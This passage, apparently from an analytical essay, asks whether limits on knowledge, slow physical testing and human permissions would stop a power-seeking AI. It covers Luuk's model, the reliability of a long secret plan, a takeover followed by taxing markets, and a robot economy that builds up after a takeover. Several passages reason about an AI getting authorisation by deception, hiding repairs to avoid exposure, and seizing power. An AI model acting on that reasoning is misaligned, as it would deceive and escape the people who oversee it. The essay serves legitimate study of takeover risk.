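*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) tries to measure how much intelligence can speed up such learning. In the paper's model, an agent repeatedly chooses an idea to test. It picks the most useful idea available with probability β and a random one otherwise. If a share r of the ideas are useful, a test succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)r.

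Suppose a tenth of the ideas are useful. An ordinary agent with a β of 0.1 succeeds in 19 per cent of its tests, so it needs about 5.3 tests for each success. A very intelligent agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds in 91 per cent and needs about 1.1. If each test takes 100 days, the ordinary agent needs about 526 days for each success and the intelligent agent about 110. The intelligent agent is nearly five times as fast, but it still has to wait more than three months for each discovery. As useful ideas become rarer, its advantage rises towards a limit of nine times (0.9/0.1).

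Luuk treats this ceiling as a general result, but it follows partly from his definition of intelligence, under which the ordinary agent picks the most useful idea a tenth of the time even if there are a million useless ones. Real people probably do worse as a problem gets harder, in which case the ratio has no fixed limit. The minimum waiting time is more convincing, since choosing better ideas does not shorten a 100-day test. A clever planner might still find a quicker test or run many at once.

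An AI can also spend longer waiting for permission than thinking. When Luuk added steps needing authorisation to a simulation with fast digital tests, the intelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. Officials know that better equipment exists, so the limit is institutional rather than a case of Hayek's knowledge problem.

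In a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor likewise argued that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices to wield power in the real world. An AI seeking power would try to influence those choices. Luuk's simulated agents had to wait for authorisation, but a real system might obtain it by deception. Luuk also accepts that slow tests offer much less protection if the AI already knows enough, or if everything it needs to do is digital.

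### A plan with 1,000 steps

A long plan can have a good chance of success if the planner repairs most failures as they happen. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and a single unrepaired failure ruins everything. Without repairs, the plan's chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If the planner immediately repairs 99 per cent of failures, only one step in 10,000 fails for good, and the plan's chance of success rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

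| Share of failures repaired | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00004 |
| 50% | 0.007 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.90 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 |

The planner is equally ignorant in every row, but its ability to recover from mistakes varies. Soviet factories also relied on correcting mistakes in the plan, since their tolkachi spent their time chasing supplies that the plan had left out or that had been promised but not delivered.

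These figures assume that steps fail independently. If failures tend to come together, the plan is more likely to finish without any, even if each step still fails 1 per cent of the time on average. In the extreme case, there is a 1 per cent chance that one shared mistake ruins every step, and nothing else can go wrong, so the plan has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding without repairs. Copies of one AI might be closer to this case because they tend to make the same mistakes. But a failure that alerts opponents would make all the later steps harder, and their success rate would fall below 99 per cent.

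The calculation also assumes that repairs are quick and that nobody notices them. A plan like this would have about ten failures on average. If each repaired failure has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the AI, and exposure ends the plan, the chance of success falls from 0.90 to about 0.55. A firm that launches a bad product can apologise and try again, but correcting a secret plan may expose it. The planner must also notice a failure before it can repair it. The vending-machine agents did not when they mistook undelivered orders for delivered ones.

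In another way, the example understates the planner's chances. Few real plans collapse because one step goes wrong; someone turned down by one bank, for example, can try another. People have also carried out very long plans with success rates well below 99 per cent. The arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that local ignorance must stop a long plan, but it does show how much depends on whether opponents can make failures hard to repair.

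### Taking power and running an economy

Drago and Laine write in a footnote that an AI could take over the world without being able to manage it well, just as many governments rule a territory while badly mismanaging it. The Bolsheviks, for example, seized power in Russia in 1917 without a workable plan for its economy. Industrial output collapsed over the next few years, partly because of the civil war. In 1921 the Bolsheviks had to let peasants and traders sell for profit again, but remained in power.

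An AI that gained power could make the same concession at once. It could leave prices, firms and shops in place and tax the businesses for whatever it needed. Millions of people would go on using their local knowledge, and the AI would mainly have to stop them from hiding their income. Hayek's knowledge problem would then be a reason for the AI to keep markets, but it would not prevent the AI from taking over.

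The full knowledge problem would return if the AI replaced the market. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, AI systems direct a rapidly growing economy of robots and eventually kill almost everybody. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, told Rodriguez in an interview that he expects superintelligent AI to be held back at some point because it cannot act directly on the physical world. He expects it would then put its resources into robotics, convert car factories and create a robot economy within months.

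Hayek's objections would apply most strongly during those months. The car factories would have worn machines and suppliers with undisclosed problems, and their workers would know things that nobody had written down. The robots would be new, so nobody could know which joint wears out first until many of them had worked for some time. Wartime governments converted factories quickly, but with the help of the people who worked there. Until robots could do every job that the power stations and mines depend on, the AI would need those people's cooperation as well as their knowledge.

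The AI would also lose information as it expanded. Once it owned every steelworks and every factory that used steel, it would have no outside price for steel, as Rothbard warned, and would have to calculate shadow prices from its own figures.

Replacing human consumers would make planning much easier. The planner would no longer need to find out whether students want portable stereos, or how many towels are worth one nappy. It could set the v's, the values of the final products, to suit its own aim. Replacing human workers with robots that shared this aim would remove most of the incentive problem inside the factories. The planner could also copy skills from one robot to another without putting them into words.

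A robot economy would have a smaller knowledge problem than a human one, but some of the problem would remain. It would still need the input requirements (the a's) and the stocks of resources (the r's), and Hayek's reply to Dobb would still apply. Robots also wouldn't make undiscovered technology easier to foresee.

Poor planning might not hold the AI back enough to matter. Suppose a well-run robot economy would double in size every year, and bad planning cuts its growth to 50 per cent a year. After ten years it would be about 58 times its original size instead of 1,024 times, but a human economy growing at 3 per cent a year would be only 1.34 times its original size. The lost growth would matter much more if the AI had a rival whose robot economy grew faster.

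The knowledge problem would also be hardest for an AI that wanted people to live well. It would have to learn what billions of people want, including things they haven't tried yet, while an AI that was indifferent to them wouldn't need to. So Hayek's argument gives us more reason to doubt that a kind AI could run everyone's life from the centre than to expect a hostile one to fail.

### What would count as evidence?

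Barak and Edelman's thought experiment could be tested with real companies. If companies run entirely by AI outgrow similar companies with human leaders and AI staff, extra intelligence is helping with long-term strategy after all. The comparison would have to last several years, because faster accounting or cheaper customer service could explain an early lead. If the human-led companies keep up even as AI improves, and the AI-run companies were free to make their own decisions, that would support Barak and Edelman.

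Progress on longer tasks is weaker evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that this length rose for the best models from about one hour in early 2025 to at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. Barak and Edelman expected training to become much harder as the delay before a reward grew, so this progress counts somewhat against their view. But these are mostly software tasks with a clear test of success, and 16 hours is far shorter than the several years they had in mind.

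If Lee is right, AI systems with access to a firm's private records will keep a large lead over general ones in that firm's own work. If Hanson is right, progress will keep depending on a wide community of users. Both views would look much less likely if a general system could join an unfamiliar factory and run it better than its managers within a few weeks. It would also count against them if each new generation of AI needed far fewer physical trials to produce a working machine. Bostrom's answer to Lee implies that the number of trials should fall this way, even in fields where engineers have little past data.

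Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that researchers can test. They predict that AI systems will not clearly beat trained teams at forecasting political events when both use the same data, and that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI that is good at winning arguments or raising money for charity would not disprove the second prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts about AI technology were remarkably accurate, while his forecasts about its effects on society mostly were not, as he has acknowledged. This supports their claim that social effects are harder to predict, but it is only one forecaster's record.

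Slow progress in the real world will be hard to interpret, because ignorance and lack of permission can cause the same delay. Company rules, for example, may have hidden some of the benefit of Alibaba's support assistant. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving some AI systems full authority but poor local information, and others good information but little authority. If the well-informed systems did badly until they got more authority, the main protection against a power-seeking AI would be the people who decide what it may do.
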